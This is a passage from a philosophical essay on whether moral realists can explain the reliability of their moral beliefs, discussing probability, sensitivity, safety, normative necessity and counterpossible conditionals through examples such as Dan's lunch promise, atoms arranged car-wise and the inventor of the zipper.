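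Schechter supports his judgement with an example about the New York subway. Suppose the number of passengers was prime on every day in March, and we could explain why each New Yorker did or didn't travel on each day. These facts entail that the totals were prime, but we still wouldn't understand why they always were. Baras answers that this is because the long list of explanations is itself so improbable. Aaron's car happened to break down on the day Dalia was at a conference, and so on for millions of people, and the chance of all this producing thirty-one primes in a row was tiny. Baras concedes that the primes might remain mysterious in a way even if we learned that this exact pattern of journeys had been highly probable all along. But he thinks that mystery would be no reason to give up any of our beliefs.

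### Coincidence as improbability

If "coincidence" means something improbable, Clarke-Doane's calculation about 2 + 3 = 5 supports Baras's argument about morality too. Let p be the principle that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong, and suppose that p is necessarily true and that our history gave us a 0.98 chance of believing it. We can't believe p falsely, so the chance that we believe it truly is also 0.98.

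The result is very different for a claim that might have been false. Baras imagines himself believing, out of wishful thinking, that a yearly collection of the ten best philosophy articles will include his own. Suppose there is a 0.98 chance that he believes this and, independently, a 0.01 chance that the editors will choose his article. The chance that he has a true belief is then 0.98 × 0.01, or just under 1%. If he turns out to be right, his wishful thinking explains why he believed it but not why he was right.

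Enoch asks why most of our moral beliefs are true, not why all of them are. If there are fifty true moral principles, and we have an independent 0.98 chance of believing each, the chance that we believe all fifty is only about 0.36, but we can expect to believe 49 of them. So if basic moral truths are necessary and our history strongly favoured the beliefs we have, the match was not improbable.

This calculation relies on objective chance. Probability can also be relative to a person's evidence. Someone who has never looked up the thirteenth decimal place of pi can reasonably think there is a one in ten chance that it is 7, although it is 7 and could not have been anything else. A critic might say that our moral beliefs are unlikely to be true given our evidence. Clarke-Doane replies that the critic would then be assuming her conclusion, since this is more or less to say that we aren't justified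 in holding those beliefs.

The calculation also assumes that p is true. Suppose that one society had a 0.98 chance of coming to believe that slavery is wrong, and another had a 0.98 chance of coming to believe that it is permissible. Each society, taking its own principle to be a necessary truth, can calculate that it had a 0.98 chance of being right. One of them had a 0.98 chance of being wrong, and neither can find out which from the calculation. Clarke-Doane accepts this sort of consequence. He says that a religious believer might argue in the same way that her beliefs about God are safe, and that this would not show that they are in good standing. Assuming that p is true is fair in a reply to Field and Enoch, who let the realist assume that most of her beliefs are true. Baras still admits to some discomfort about it, because it seems natural to set a belief aside when someone questions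 whether it is true.

The figure of 0.98 is also an assumption. Baras worries that because people disagree deeply about morality and individuals change their minds, perhaps no good explanation of his moral beliefs would make exactly those beliefs highly probable. The figure also depends on the point from which we calculate the probability, as one of Lutz's examples shows. A stage magician hypnotises Connie so that whenever she hears a bell, she believes that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. He chose the claim at random and thinks it is false, but it is a necessary truth. Once Connie is hypnotised, hearing a bell will almost certainly give her a true belief. The chance of her ending up with a true belief is much lower if we calculate it from before the magician made his choice. Baras's account favours the earlier starting point, because he requires the explanation itself to be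 fairly probable. But he does not say how far back to go, and it may have been likely that social primates would come to value kindness even if it was not likely that social primates would exist.

Schechter doubts that the problem is improbability. If you toss a coin twenty times, the exact sequence you get has a probability of about one in a million, and you don't suspect anything. If a series of tosses spelled out the opening lines of *Hamlet* in Morse code, you would demand an explanation, although that sequence was no less probable than any other of the same length. He also imagines an oracle with an excellent record who tells you that your moral beliefs are highly reliable. You would then have strong evidence of the match, but how a non-naturalist could explain it would still be mysterious. Many philosophers reply that although improbable facts don't always call for explanation, probable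 ones never do. If they are right, Baras's argument succeeds wherever its assumptions hold. Baras has since argued, in a 2022 book, that ordinary reasoning about probability accounts for most of the examples that make some facts seem specially striking.

Lutz has a different account of what is wrong in Connie's case. He thinks she is right only by accident because her belief has nothing to do with what methane is made of, so it makes no difference how probable her belief was. A non-naturalist who agrees with him about Connie needs more than Baras's explanation. Enoch's might serve her better, since in it our ancestors' need to survive shaped our judgements and the goodness of survival helps to make those judgements true.

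## A promise to meet for lunch: necessary principles and contingent verdicts

Baras's explanation covers basic moral principles, which he takes to be necessary. But most moral beliefs people act on are about particular people and events. These could have been different, so it might take luck to be right about them, as it did with the philosophy collection.

In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke give the example of Dan, who promised to meet Dustin for lunch and believes that he has an obligation to go. They call the obligation pro tanto, which means that it counts in favour of going but something more important could outweigh it. If Dan's daughter breaks her arm at noon, he should take her to hospital, although he still has a reason to be at the restaurant.

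Dan can reach his belief by combining a moral principle, that promises create pro tanto obligations, with a non-moral fact, that he promised to meet Dustin. He could easily have turned the invitation down, so his obligation is contingent. Most realists think the principle, by contrast, could not have been false.

### What Dan would have believed

To find out whether Dan's belief is sensitive, we ask what he would have believed if he had had no obligation to go:

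1. We look for the nearest possible world in which he has no obligation. If the principle is necessary, there is no world in which he makes the promise and it creates no obligation. So in the nearest one he probably didn't make it. Perhaps he had a dentist's appointment and told Dustin he couldn't come.
2. We keep his method the same. He still works out what he owes people by remembering what he told them and applying the principle.
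3. In that world he remembers saying no, so he doesn't believe that he has an obligation to go. His actual belief is therefore sensitive.

Obligations depend on other things too, such as whether Dustin is a friend who needs Dan's help, so the nearest world without the obligation must also be one in which Dustin doesn't need him. Dan may also be badly informed about the non-moral facts. Suppose that Dustin nearly cancelled this morning while Dan's phone was off. If the nearest world without an obligation is one in which Dustin did cancel, Dan would still have believed that he had to go, so his belief is insensitive. But this is because he wouldn't have seen the message, and his non-moral belief that Dustin is expecting him would be insensitive for the same reason.

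Nicholas Sturgeon used this kind of reasoning in reply to Gilbert Harman, who argued that we don't need moral facts to explain why people make moral judgements. In Harman's example, you see some children setting fire to a cat and judge that they are doing something wrong. Korman, in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, considers what you would have judged if they had been doing nothing wrong. Burning a cat would be innocent only in far-fetched worlds, such as one where fire doesn't affect cats or where burning this one foils a terrorist plot. In the nearest worlds where the children do nothing wrong, they are arm-wrestling or racing their bikes, and you wouldn't have judged that wrong unless you think children are always misbehaving.

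Clarke-Doane and Baras apply the same reasoning to the belief that Hitler was wicked. Sturgeon had already used Hitler as an example. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 6: Sturgeon, "Moral Explanations"* (2009), he thought that if Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-importance that led him to order the extermination of the Jews, and that without that order we would probably not have judged him depraved.

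Clarke-Doane thinks the belief that Bush's invasion of Iraq was wrong is also sensitive, but this is less clear. Perhaps the invasion would have been justified if Iraq had been about to attack someone, and some opponents would have condemned it anyway because they distrusted Bush. Sturgeon accepted that it is usually an empirical question whether our judgements would have changed if the moral facts had, and the answer may differ between people.

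### Could Dan easily have been wrong?

To test whether Dan's belief is safe, we also have to consider similar questions, such as whether he must return a book he borrowed. He would go wrong if he remembered a promise he never made, forgot one he had made, or no longer thought that promises mattered.

Korman and Locke describe how Dan could justify the belief that he is safe from moral mistakes. In all nearby worlds, whether he has to meet Dustin depends on things like his promise and Dustin's needs. Evolution has disposed people to respond to such things when they form beliefs about their obligations, and it would not have gone very differently in nearby worlds. So Dan could not easily have formed a belief about lunch that ignored these things. Critics who think that our moral dispositions could easily have been different will reject this step. If Dan is forgetful about appointments, his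 belief about lunch is unsafe for another reason, but so is his belief that he promised.

Some beliefs that sound like principles resemble Dan's verdict about lunch. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, discuss the belief that it is good to feed one's children. They suggest that if this were false, it would be for some mundane reason, such as parents being so prone to overfeeding their children that nannies or doctors should feed them instead. People would then know about the danger and wouldn't think it good for parents to feed their children. So the belief is sensitive. It is also contingent, because it depends on facts about parents and food as well as on a more basic principle, such as that it is good for children to survive.

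### The argument from supervenience

So far the necessity of the principles has been an assumption. Clarke-Doane and Baras support it with the argument from supervenience that the bank manager's case illustrated. Applied to Dan, it goes as follows:

1. List all the non-moral features of Dan's situation, including his promise, Dustin's expectations and everything else. The list may be infinitely long. Call the whole of it F.
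2. Dan has an obligation to go. Call this moral feature M.
3. By supervenience, nobody in any possible world could have F and lack M.
4. It is therefore a necessary truth that, for all x, if x has F, then x has M.

They call truths of this kind explanatorily basic, and they call contingent truths such as the one about Hitler non-basic.

This argument proves less than the realist might want, because the conditional in step 4 applies only to people whose situations are exactly like Dan's. The principle that promises create obligations is far more general, and supervenience doesn't settle whether it is necessary. It might be true of every promise ever made but false of promises made under some form of mind control that nobody has invented. Someone who believes the principle needs a separate reason to think it is necessary, or has to qualify it until it is.

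Clarke-Doane replies to critics who doubt that basic moral principles are necessary. People ordinarily think that these principles are necessary, just as they think that they are true, and he takes both beliefs to have a similar standing. So a critic who wants to undermine our justification for our moral beliefs can't simply assume that the principles are contingent. She needs evidence that they are, and he observes that debunkers have usually granted that the principles are necessary.

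### Verdicts on loan

If the principles are necessary truths that people reliably believe, then most everyday moral beliefs pass both tests as long as people know the relevant non-moral facts. The non-naturalist doesn't have to say that Dan's obligation affected him, because Dan needed only to remember his promise and apply the principle.

But he could have reasoned in the same way from a false principle. Suppose Rosa believes that spilling salt creates an obligation to throw a pinch of it over her left shoulder. She believes she has this obligation when and only when she has spilled salt, so her beliefs follow her spills as closely as Dan's follow his promises. If she assumes her principle, she can repeat his argument and conclude that her beliefs are sensitive and safe. In fact she has no such obligation, so the nearest world in which she doesn't have it is the actual one, where she believes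 that she does.

Korman draws the same contrast between realists and error theorists, who think nothing has any moral properties. For an error theorist, the nearest world in which the children are doing nothing wrong is the actual one, where they are burning the cat and you judge it to be wrong. So she thinks your judgement is insensitive, whereas a realist thinks it is sensitive. Korman concludes that nobody can settle whether the judgement is sensitive without first taking a view on the moral facts. He thinks realists may rely on their own view here, just as they may in deciding whether to call the police.

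That seems right as a reply to Field and Enoch, who allow it. But it means the sensitivity of everyday verdicts is no evidence for the principles behind them. Even Korman and Locke, who defend debunking arguments, grant that if Dan's obligation depends on his promise in the way he thinks, he could not easily have been mistaken about it. They object that his reason for thinking he is safe from error relies on a moral belief, so anything that undermines the belief also undermines the reason. A critic therefore gains little by arguing that our judgements about lunch dates or Hitler would have been the same if the moral facts had been different, and does better to ask how we came to be right about the principles.

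### Normative necessity

Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen think moral principles are necessary only in a weaker sense than most realists suppose. According to the blog post *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, Fine argued in 2002 that necessity has three sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order. Gold must have 79 protons because of what gold is. If nothing can travel faster than light, that is because of the laws of nature. If causing gratuitous suffering must be wrong, that is because of the normative order. Fine thought none of these kinds of necessity could be defined in terms of the others.

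Rosen's *What Is Normative Necessity?* (2020) defines a truth as normatively necessary if it would have been true no matter how the non-normative facts had been, and argues that non-naturalists should settle for this kind of necessity. Rosen relies on Fine's view that metaphysical necessity comes from the natures of things. For non-naturalists, wrongness does not consist in any natural feature, so its nature doesn't seem to settle which acts are wrong, and neither does the nature of suffering. It is therefore metaphysically possible for someone to cause gratuitous suffering without doing wrong, although no change in the non-normative facts would have made this happen.

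Rosen (2017), in *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, applies the view to T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon explains particular facts about reasons much as Korman and Locke explain Dan's obligation, by combining contingent non-normative facts with "pure" normative principles. He suggests that the principles are metaphysically necessary, but Rosen argues that Scanlon's other commitments should lead him to accept that some are not. In *What is a Moral Law?* (2017), Rosen discusses a similar view, on which a moral law is a true generalisation that, by normative necessity, whatever has a certain feature is, for example, wrong.

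The drawback is that supervenience no longer holds in every possible world. In some possible world, a perfect duplicate of the bank manager's embezzlement is not wrong. *Supervenience and the Autonomy of Essence* (2024) notes that Rosen called supervenience "the least controversial thesis in metaethics" in a paper that attacks it. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, also thinks that non-naturalists should reject it, because we can conceive of a world that matches ours in every other respect but in which, say, the Holocaust was not an atrocity. Many people will think that non-naturalism must be false if it allows for such a world. Rosen can reply that no change in the non-normative facts would have brought that world about, so nobody has to take it into account when deciding what to do.

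### What happens to the two tests

If Rosen is right, there is a possible world that is like ours in every non-moral respect but in which Dan makes his promise and has no obligation to keep it. A world in which he turns Dustin down, by contrast, differs from ours in what he said, where he eats and much else. If the world with the different moral principle is nearer, Dan's belief that he has to go to lunch is insensitive, because he would have the same memories and upbringing there and would still believe it.

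Clarke-Doane and Baras say that worlds with different principles are "presumably" more distant. Rosen's definition doesn't settle this, since it concerns how the principles would have been if the non-normative facts had differed, not how things would have been if Dan had had no obligation. But the way we think about laws of nature supports Clarke-Doane and Baras. Many philosophers think the laws of physics could have been different, yet when we ask what would have happened if the kettle had not boiled, we imagine that someone forgot to switch it on, not that electricity no longer heats water. If we hold moral laws fixed in the same way, the beliefs about Dan's lunch and Hitler's wickedness are still sensitive.

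Sturgeon also considered what we would have believed if Hitler had been exactly as he was but not depraved. He accepted that we might still have thought him depraved, but pointed out that physicists are in the same position. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber believes that a proton has passed through. If her theory were wrong and such trails did not indicate protons, she would still have believed it.

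If the principle itself is metaphysically necessary, Dan's belief in it is trivially sensitive. If it is only normatively necessary, there are possible worlds in which it is false. The nearest of these presumably have the same non-moral facts as ours, since the principle would have held whatever those facts had been. Dan would still have believed it there, so his actual belief is insensitive. A non-naturalist who agrees with Rosen therefore cannot use the easiest defence of her principles against the sensitivity test. She may not mind if she also agrees with Korman and Locke that sensitivity is unimportant, a view they say nearly all epistemologists now hold.

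She can still argue that her belief in the principle is safe, because no change in the non-normative facts, such as a different election result or a colder climate, would have made the principle false. The principle is false only in worlds with different moral laws. If we measure nearness by non-moral differences, worlds that differ from ours only in their moral laws are as near as any could be, and every belief in a moral principle is unsafe. If a change in the moral laws counts as a large difference, as a change in the laws of physics usually does, those worlds are remote, and her belief is safe provided that she could not easily have come to believe something else.

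Baras's calculation raises the same issue, because he gave moral principles a probability of 1 on the ground that they are necessary. Someone who thinks the laws of physics are contingent can still say there was never any chance of their failing. Rosen's non-naturalist could say the same about moral laws, but she would have to argue for it, whereas a realist who thinks the principles are metaphysically necessary needs no further argument.

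## A car made of atoms: is sensitivity trivial for moral principles?

In a 2001 book, Richard Joyce compared two worlds, one with real moral requirements that would make people's moral judgements true and one with none. He argued that natural selection would have led people to make the same judgements in both. Michael Ruse had drawn a similar comparison in 1986. If they are right, it seems that we would have believed that killing for fun is wrong even if it were not, which would make the belief insensitive.

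Joyce later compared learning how evolution gave us our moral beliefs to learning that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. You would have believed that he lost even if he had won, so you should stop believing it until you have looked it up. Clarke-Doane objects that Napoleon could have won, so there is a possible world in which he won and the pill made you believe that he lost. But if moral principles are necessary, there is no possible world in which killing for fun is permissible and people believe that it is wrong. According to Clarke-Doane, Joyce no longer wishes to rely on such counterfactuals.

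### Losing your hands

Joyce's comparison changes every moral fact at once, whereas sensitivity concerns one belief at a time. Nozick's treatment of scepticism shows why this matters. Your belief that you have hands is sensitive because, if you had none, you would probably have lost them in an accident and would see that they were missing. Worlds in which you are a handless brain in a vat with your current experiences are too unlike ours to count against its sensitivity, as with the tree in your garden.

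Worlds in which you are a handless brain in a vat do count against your belief that you are not one, because they are the nearest worlds in which that belief is false. As Topey explains in *Saving Sensitivity*, Nozick accepted the result that you know you have hands but don't know that you are not a handless brain in a vat.

So even if people would have had the same moral beliefs in a world with no moral facts, it doesn't follow that any particular moral belief is insensitive. Dan would not have believed that he had to go to lunch if he had turned the invitation down, whatever he would have believed in Joyce's second world. But the comparison with that world does threaten beliefs in moral principles. No change in who killed whom could make it permissible to kill for fun, so a world in which the principle against it is false would have to be something like Joyce's second world. The realist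 replies that there is no such world.

### Why the realist's beliefs pass

Whether this reply works depends on how we understand claims about what would have been so if something else had been so. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On this account, as Topey sets it out, "if p were the case, q would be the case" is true if and only if one of two things holds:

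1. In the worlds most like ours in which p is true, q is also true.
2. There are no possible worlds in which p is true.

"If you had dropped that glass, it would have broken" is true in the first way if the glass breaks in the nearest worlds where you drop it. The second clause covers counterpossibles, conditionals about what would be true if something impossible were true. Philosophers call these vacuously true because no world could make them false. In the same way, a teacher with no pupils can truthfully say that all her pupils passed.

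The realist can now show that her belief in a moral principle is sensitive:

1. It is necessary that killing for fun is wrong, so there is no possible world in which it isn't.
2. Her belief is sensitive if, had killing for fun not been wrong and had she used the same method, she would not have believed that it was wrong.
3. There is no possible world in which killing for fun is not wrong and she uses that method.
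4. By the second clause, the conditional in step 2 is true, so her belief is sensitive.

This argument does not depend on her method. Lewis wrote in 1986 that believing a necessary truth is "an infallible method of being right", whatever the truth is about and however the belief arose. Many philosophers cite this remark as the source of the argument, though Topey doubts that Lewis meant it that way.

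A belief in a false principle fails the test, as Rosa's beliefs about spilled salt do. But when the principle is true, the test doesn't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

In *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds*, Melchior (2020) illustrates the problem by describing Damien, a poor mathematician born into a cult that teaches that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666. Damien therefore believes that 352 + 314 = 666, which happens to be right. His belief is sensitive, because the sum could not have been anything else.

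Nozick knew about this problem and relied on another condition, now called adherence. It requires that if p were true and the person used the same method, she would believe p. This rules out lucky guesses, because a guesser could easily have guessed something else. But it doesn't rule out Damien's belief, since he is so devoted to the cult that he would not have given any other answer. Someone who believed a true moral principle out of the same kind of dogmatism would also meet both of Nozick's conditions.

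Roland and Cogburn write in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths* that theories based on sensitivity have a well-known fault, which is that anyone who believes a necessary truth trivially counts as knowing it. Collin (2018) notes that safety also has trouble with necessary truths and that philosophers have done little work on the problem.

The second clause also has an awkward result for the dispute with Joyce. "If killing for fun had not been wrong, we would still have believed that it was" is a counterpossible too, so on the standard account it is vacuously true, as is the seemingly opposite conditional that the realist needs. A realist who relies on the standard account therefore has not refuted what Joyce said about his two worlds, and neither conditional shows whether our beliefs respond to the moral facts.

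### Are some counterpossibles false?

Many philosophers think the standard account is mistaken because some counterpossibles are false. Field's example uses the axiom of choice, the principle that you can pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even an infinite one. Most mathematicians accept the axiom, and if it is true, it is presumably necessary. But they can still say what would follow if it were false. For instance, the Banach–Tarski theorem would fail. This theorem states that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together again as two balls of the original size. On the standard account, it is equally true that the theorem would still hold if the axiom were false.

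Liggins gives a more ordinary example, which Topey reports. Pierre devotes his life to proving a conjecture, and is disappointed when its negation is proved instead. It seems sensible to ask how he would have felt if he had proved the conjecture, and to answer that he would have been happy.

Moral philosophers reason in this way too. A common objection to utilitarianism is that if it were true, it would be right to convict an innocent person whenever that was the only way to prevent a deadly riot. If utilitarianism is necessarily false, this conditional is a counterpossible. But nobody thinks the utilitarian could just as well reply that if her theory were true, convicting him would be wrong.

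Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 that "if p were the case, q would be the case" is true if q is true in the nearest worlds, possible or impossible, in which p is true. One of his examples is about Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have, since nothing connected them with Hobbes. Nolan's account fits both judgements, because in the nearest worlds where Hobbes succeeds, the children are as indifferent as they actually were. Others have since defended similar accounts, and Melchior mentions recent arguments from scientific practice and from the theory of computability.

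Timothy Williamson defends the standard account. Melchior reports one of Williamson's objections to the view that counterpossibles can be false. Mathematicians often prove a claim by supposing that it is false and working out what would then be the case until they reach a contradiction, and Williamson thinks this would be a mistake if that view were right.

Williamson also tries to explain why some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents seem false. We normally assume that "if p were the case, q would be the case" and "if p were the case, q would not be the case" cannot both be true. This rule of thumb works well when p is possible, but we also apply it when p is impossible, and so reject one of the pair because the other seems right. Melchior thinks that Francesco Berto and his colleagues have answered these objections. They argue, for example, that Williamson's explanation doesn't generalise.

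Williamson's explanation would apply to Joyce's two worlds. Joyce's conditional sounds right, so we conclude that the realist's conditional is false. If Williamson is correct, that inference is a mistake. But the realist gains little by pointing this out, since Damien could defend his belief about 666 in the same way.

### What stays the same in an impossible world

If we allow impossible worlds, we have to decide which of them are nearest. Nolan suggests ranking them by similarity, as we do possible worlds. The furthest worlds are those in which everything is true. He also conjectures that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one. This would leave the standard account unchanged for ordinary counterfactuals, such as the one about the glass.

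Melchior tests this proposal on three pocket calculators that each correctly show that 13 × 14 = 182. The first always gives the right answer, the second gives random answers, and the third shows 182 whatever you enter. On the standard account, a belief based on any of them is sensitive. Under the proposal, we look instead at the nearest impossible worlds in which 13 × 14 is not 182. There the third calculator still shows 182, since it works the same way, and the second might show anything, including 182, so beliefs based on these two are insensitive. Melchior says that the first calculator would show the new right answer, so a belief based on it is sensitive. These results match our ordinary judgements about who knows the answer.

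But Melchior keeps different things fixed in the two cases. For the third calculator he keeps the way it is built, and for the first he keeps its reliability. One might object that if the first calculator were built exactly as it is, its circuits would still produce 182. Melchior could reply that we don't know this, because the circuits obey the laws of physics and physicists state those laws in mathematical terms. Field mentions a related argument on behalf of the platonist. If science cannot do without mathematics, the same laws would have had different observable consequences had the mathematical facts been different.

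Another of Melchior's examples, "if water were H3O, then all textbooks about chemistry would be incorrect", depends on a similar choice. It sounds true if we imagine the textbooks staying the same. But we could also say that if water were H3O, chemists would have discovered this and written different textbooks. Topey points out that, as Lewis accepted, there is no single correct measure of similarity between worlds, and which similarities matter depends on context.

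Both readings are reasonable for water, because the number of hydrogen atoms in a molecule affects what chemists measure. A second reading is harder to find for moral principles if non-naturalism is true. The wrongness of killing for fun has no effects on anyone, so a world where such killing is not wrong can match ours in every physical detail, including people's brains. That seems to be the nearest world where the principle is false, and people there still believe it. A realist could insist on holding the reliability of our moral judgement fixed instead, as Melchior does with the first calculator. She would then have to explain how our beliefs could have changed along with facts that have no effect on them, which the critic says she can't do.

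### The belief that you are sitting in a car

The realist's belief that killing for fun is wrong is therefore trivially sensitive on the standard account of counterfactuals, and probably insensitive on an account that includes impossible worlds. Clarke-Doane argues that neither account helps the critic, because if moral principles are insensitive, so are principles that nobody in this debate wants to give up.

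His example is the principle that atoms arranged car-wise compose a car. Atoms are arranged car-wise if they are arranged as they are wherever we would ordinarily say that there is a car. The principle sounds too obvious to mention, but some philosophers deny claims like it. According to Peter van Inwagen and Trenton Merricks, for example, particles arranged rock-wise do not compose a rock. Where we take ourselves to see a rock, there are only the particles. Most philosophers think that they are wrong, and that the true principles about what composes what are necessary, as moral principles are. The argument then goes as follows:

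1. Suppose, although it is impossible, that atoms arranged car-wise did not compose a car.
2. The atoms in the car park would still be where they are and reflect the same light into your eyes. You would still believe that they composed a car.
3. Your belief that atoms arranged car-wise compose a car is therefore insensitive.
4. If this undermines your belief in the principle, it presumably also undermines your belief that you are sitting in a car, since you couldn't be sitting in one if there were no cars.

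Clarke-Doane concludes that it is unreasonable to demand sensitivity on an account that includes impossible worlds, because the demand would rule out much of what we ordinarily think we know. On the standard account, the demand is harmless because the realist can meet it. Either way, the critic has not shown a problem specific to our moral beliefs.

Considered alone, the belief that you are sitting in a car would pass the sensitivity test. In the nearest world where it is false, you took the bus, and you would have noticed. Dan's belief about lunch also passes when considered alone. But each belief depends on a principle that fails the test once we include impossible worlds, and Clarke-Doane argues that we can't reject one belief on this ground and keep the other.

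This is a problem for Field, who wants to show that mathematical beliefs are worse off than perceptual ones. It is also a problem for Sharon Street, who says her evolutionary argument doesn't threaten beliefs about things like fires, predators and cliffs. She argues that such beliefs were useful to our ancestors because there really were fires that could burn them and cliffs they could fall off. But if particles arranged cliff-wise did not compose a cliff, people who walked over the edge would still have died, and natural selection would still have favoured those who believed in cliffs.

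In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane makes the broader claim that we would still have believed virtually any necessary truth we believe if it had been false. On that view, a critic who demands sensitivity on the non-standard account must become a sceptic about necessary truths in general. The broader claim seems too strong, because chemists would presumably have noticed if water had been H3O. But the argument about cars needs only the claim that whether atoms compose a car makes no difference to what we experience, and the non-naturalist says the same about wrongness.

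### How similar are cars and wrongness?

A critic might say that the principle about cars is true because of what "car" means. Anyone who understands the word and knows how the atoms are arranged can work out that there is a car. But two people who both understand the word "wrong" can agree about every non-moral feature of an act and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, discusses a reply of this kind with the example of a restaurant called the Diner. If people pay to eat there, it makes no sense to wonder whether the Diner is really a restaurant rather than, say, a bank. But it does make sense to wonder whether there are any restaurants, because philosophers who believe only in suitably arranged particles say there are none. Citing Hume and Kant, Clarke-Doane finds it hard to see how anything could exist by definition.

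The critic may answer that there are two separate worries. One is whether anything has the property, for example whether there are any restaurants. The other, which is the troubling one in ethics, is which things have the property if anything does. Clarke-Doane thinks this distinction makes no difference, because we can always turn the second worry into the first. Suppose it were part of the meaning of "wrong" that killing for fun is wrong. We could no longer ask whether killing for fun might lack wrongness, but we could ask whether wrongness exists, or only a very similar property that killing for fun lacks. The possibility that only the similar property exists would be just as hard to rule out as the original worry.

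His reply depends on van Inwagen's view making sense. Some philosophers think that once we have said how the atoms are arranged, there is no further question whether they compose a car. If they are right, we can't suppose that the principle is false, any more than we can suppose that there are married bachelors, and the comparison with morality fails. But van Inwagen's critics usually argue that his view is false, not that it makes no sense.

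A more important difference is how much we would lose by giving up the insensitive beliefs. Someone who stops believing in cars can still believe that atoms arranged car-wise are coming towards her. This belief is sensitive, and it is all she needs to know to cross the road safely. If she stops believing that killing for fun is wrong, she can still believe that it causes suffering, but that belief doesn't settle what she ought to do. So a critic who applied the test strictly could say that we would lose very little in the case of cars and a great deal in ethics.

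Some philosophers accept something like this consequence. Mark Heller thought that if we divide the world into objects in whatever way suits our purposes, there is little chance that we have divided it correctly. In a 2014 paper, Korman also took seriously the idea that debunking arguments threaten belief in ordinary objects. Others avoid the problem by holding that there are far more objects than we notice, so that whichever ones we had picked out would have existed. This resembles Balaguer's view of mathematics, and likewise helps more with safety than with sensitivity, because if there had been no cars among all those objects, we would still have believed that there were.

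So Clarke-Doane's argument doesn't work against everyone. A critic who is willing to give up belief in cars can still demand sensitivity, but Field and Street can't, because they don't want to undermine ordinary perceptual beliefs. Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, restates the argument with tables in place of cars and grants that realists can trivially satisfy sensitivity. Bhogal thinks the trouble with non-naturalism is that it makes the match between belief and fact a coincidence, and notes that this case against it would be easier to make if beliefs did not have to be sensitive.

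### White's juror

Another reason to doubt the demand for sensitivity has nothing to do with necessary truths. Topey takes an example from White's *You just believe that because* (2010). A juror has heard abundant evidence that the defendant is guilty, and she believes that there was no elaborate conspiracy to frame him by planting all the evidence. If there had been one, she would have heard the same evidence and still believed that there wasn't. Her belief is insensitive, but it seems perfectly justified.

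The juror's case matters more for the reliability challenge than Ernie's bag of rubbish did, because many versions of the challenge are about justification. Ernie's case suggests that a person can know something although her belief is insensitive, but a critic could still say that insensitivity undermines justification. The juror could learn that her belief is insensitive just by thinking about what a conspiracy would involve, and she would have no reason to change her verdict. So if a moral realist admits that her belief in a principle is insensitive, it doesn't follow that she should give it up.

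In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey accepts that cases like this refute the simple requirement, but thinks sensitivity still matters as a sign that a belief responds to the facts. For example, your belief that you don't falsely believe you have hands is insensitive, because if it were false, you would believe you had hands and so would still think you were right. But you hold it partly on the same grounds as your belief that you have hands, which is sensitive, and having hands guarantees that you don't falsely believe you have them. Topey thinks the insensitive belief therefore inherits its responsiveness from the sensitive one.

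The juror's belief might inherit its responsiveness in a similar way. Suppose she believes that the defendant left fingerprints on the safe. This belief is sensitive, because the police would probably have found none if he had not been there. If he left the fingerprints, nobody planted them, so nobody planted all the evidence.

This repair is harder to extend to moral principles. Dan's belief that he has to go to lunch is sensitive, but he reached it by relying on the principle that promises create obligations. His belief in the principle can't inherit its responsiveness from a verdict he based on that principle. He might do better with a verdict he reached without any principle in mind, such as the judgement that the children burning the cat are doing wrong. But the non-naturalist holds that the wrongness had no effect on him there either. He responded to the cat's suffering, which guarantees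 that the children are doing wrong only if causing such suffering is wrong.

Topey instead proposes that, for necessary truths, the worlds that matter are those a person can't rule out a priori, even if some are metaphysically impossible.

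## The inventor of the zipper: which possibilities count

Whether a belief in a necessary truth is sensitive or safe depends on which possible worlds we consider. Topey chooses among them by asking what the reliability challenge is for. A critic who demands an explanation of our reliability suspects that our beliefs, if true, are true by accident. Topey argues that we should test this suspicion by looking at the worlds that, for all we can be certain of, might turn out to be the one we live in.

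Philosophers call such worlds epistemically possible, and some of them are metaphysically impossible. Gold atoms could not have had 80 protons, but before physicists counted the protons, nobody could rule out that there were 80.

### The doctor's conditional

Topey adapts an example from Dorothy Edgington. A doctor sees her patient start to convulse. She reasons that if he had taken arsenic, he would be convulsing, and that nothing else would explain the convulsions, so he probably took arsenic. She is using a conditional to find out what her own world is like. For all she knows, the world in which he took arsenic is her own. By contrast, someone who says that she would have spoken Spanish if she had been born in Peru already knows that she wasn't born there.

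Topey thinks that when we ask whether our beliefs are sensitive, we reason as the doctor does. We want to know whether we have picked out the way things are from all the ways they might be. But the example doesn't show that metaphysically impossible worlds matter, since the patient could have taken arsenic. His main argument therefore relies on a stranger case, based on one by Gareth Evans.

### Julius

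Suppose the zipper is a new invention, and we agree to use the name "Julius" for whoever invented it in the actual world, if anyone did. We also agree that "actual" always refers to our world, even when people in other possible worlds use the word. The inventor was Whitcomb L. Judson, so Julius is Judson. Suppose also that Judson was first only because a rival with a very similar design died in a freak accident before finishing it. You believe that Julius invented the zipper if anyone did.

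If we consult metaphysically possible worlds, this belief fails both tests:

1. In some near world, the rival lived and invented the zipper. It is false there that Julius invented the zipper if anyone did, because Julius is Judson and somebody else invented it.
2. Your counterpart in that world has agreed to use the name in the same way. But "actual" picks out our world even when he uses it, so his "Julius" refers to Judson too.
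3. He takes his own world to be the actual one, so he believes that Julius invented the zipper if anyone did, and he is wrong.
4. Your belief is therefore unsafe, since you could easily have held it when it was false. It is also insensitive, because the nearest worlds in which it is false are worlds like his, where you still hold it.

It would be silly to worry about this. Your counterpart is mistaken only because his world isn't the actual one. You could never discover that you were in his position, because whoever turns out to have invented the zipper is Julius.

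The belief passes if we consult epistemically possible worlds instead:

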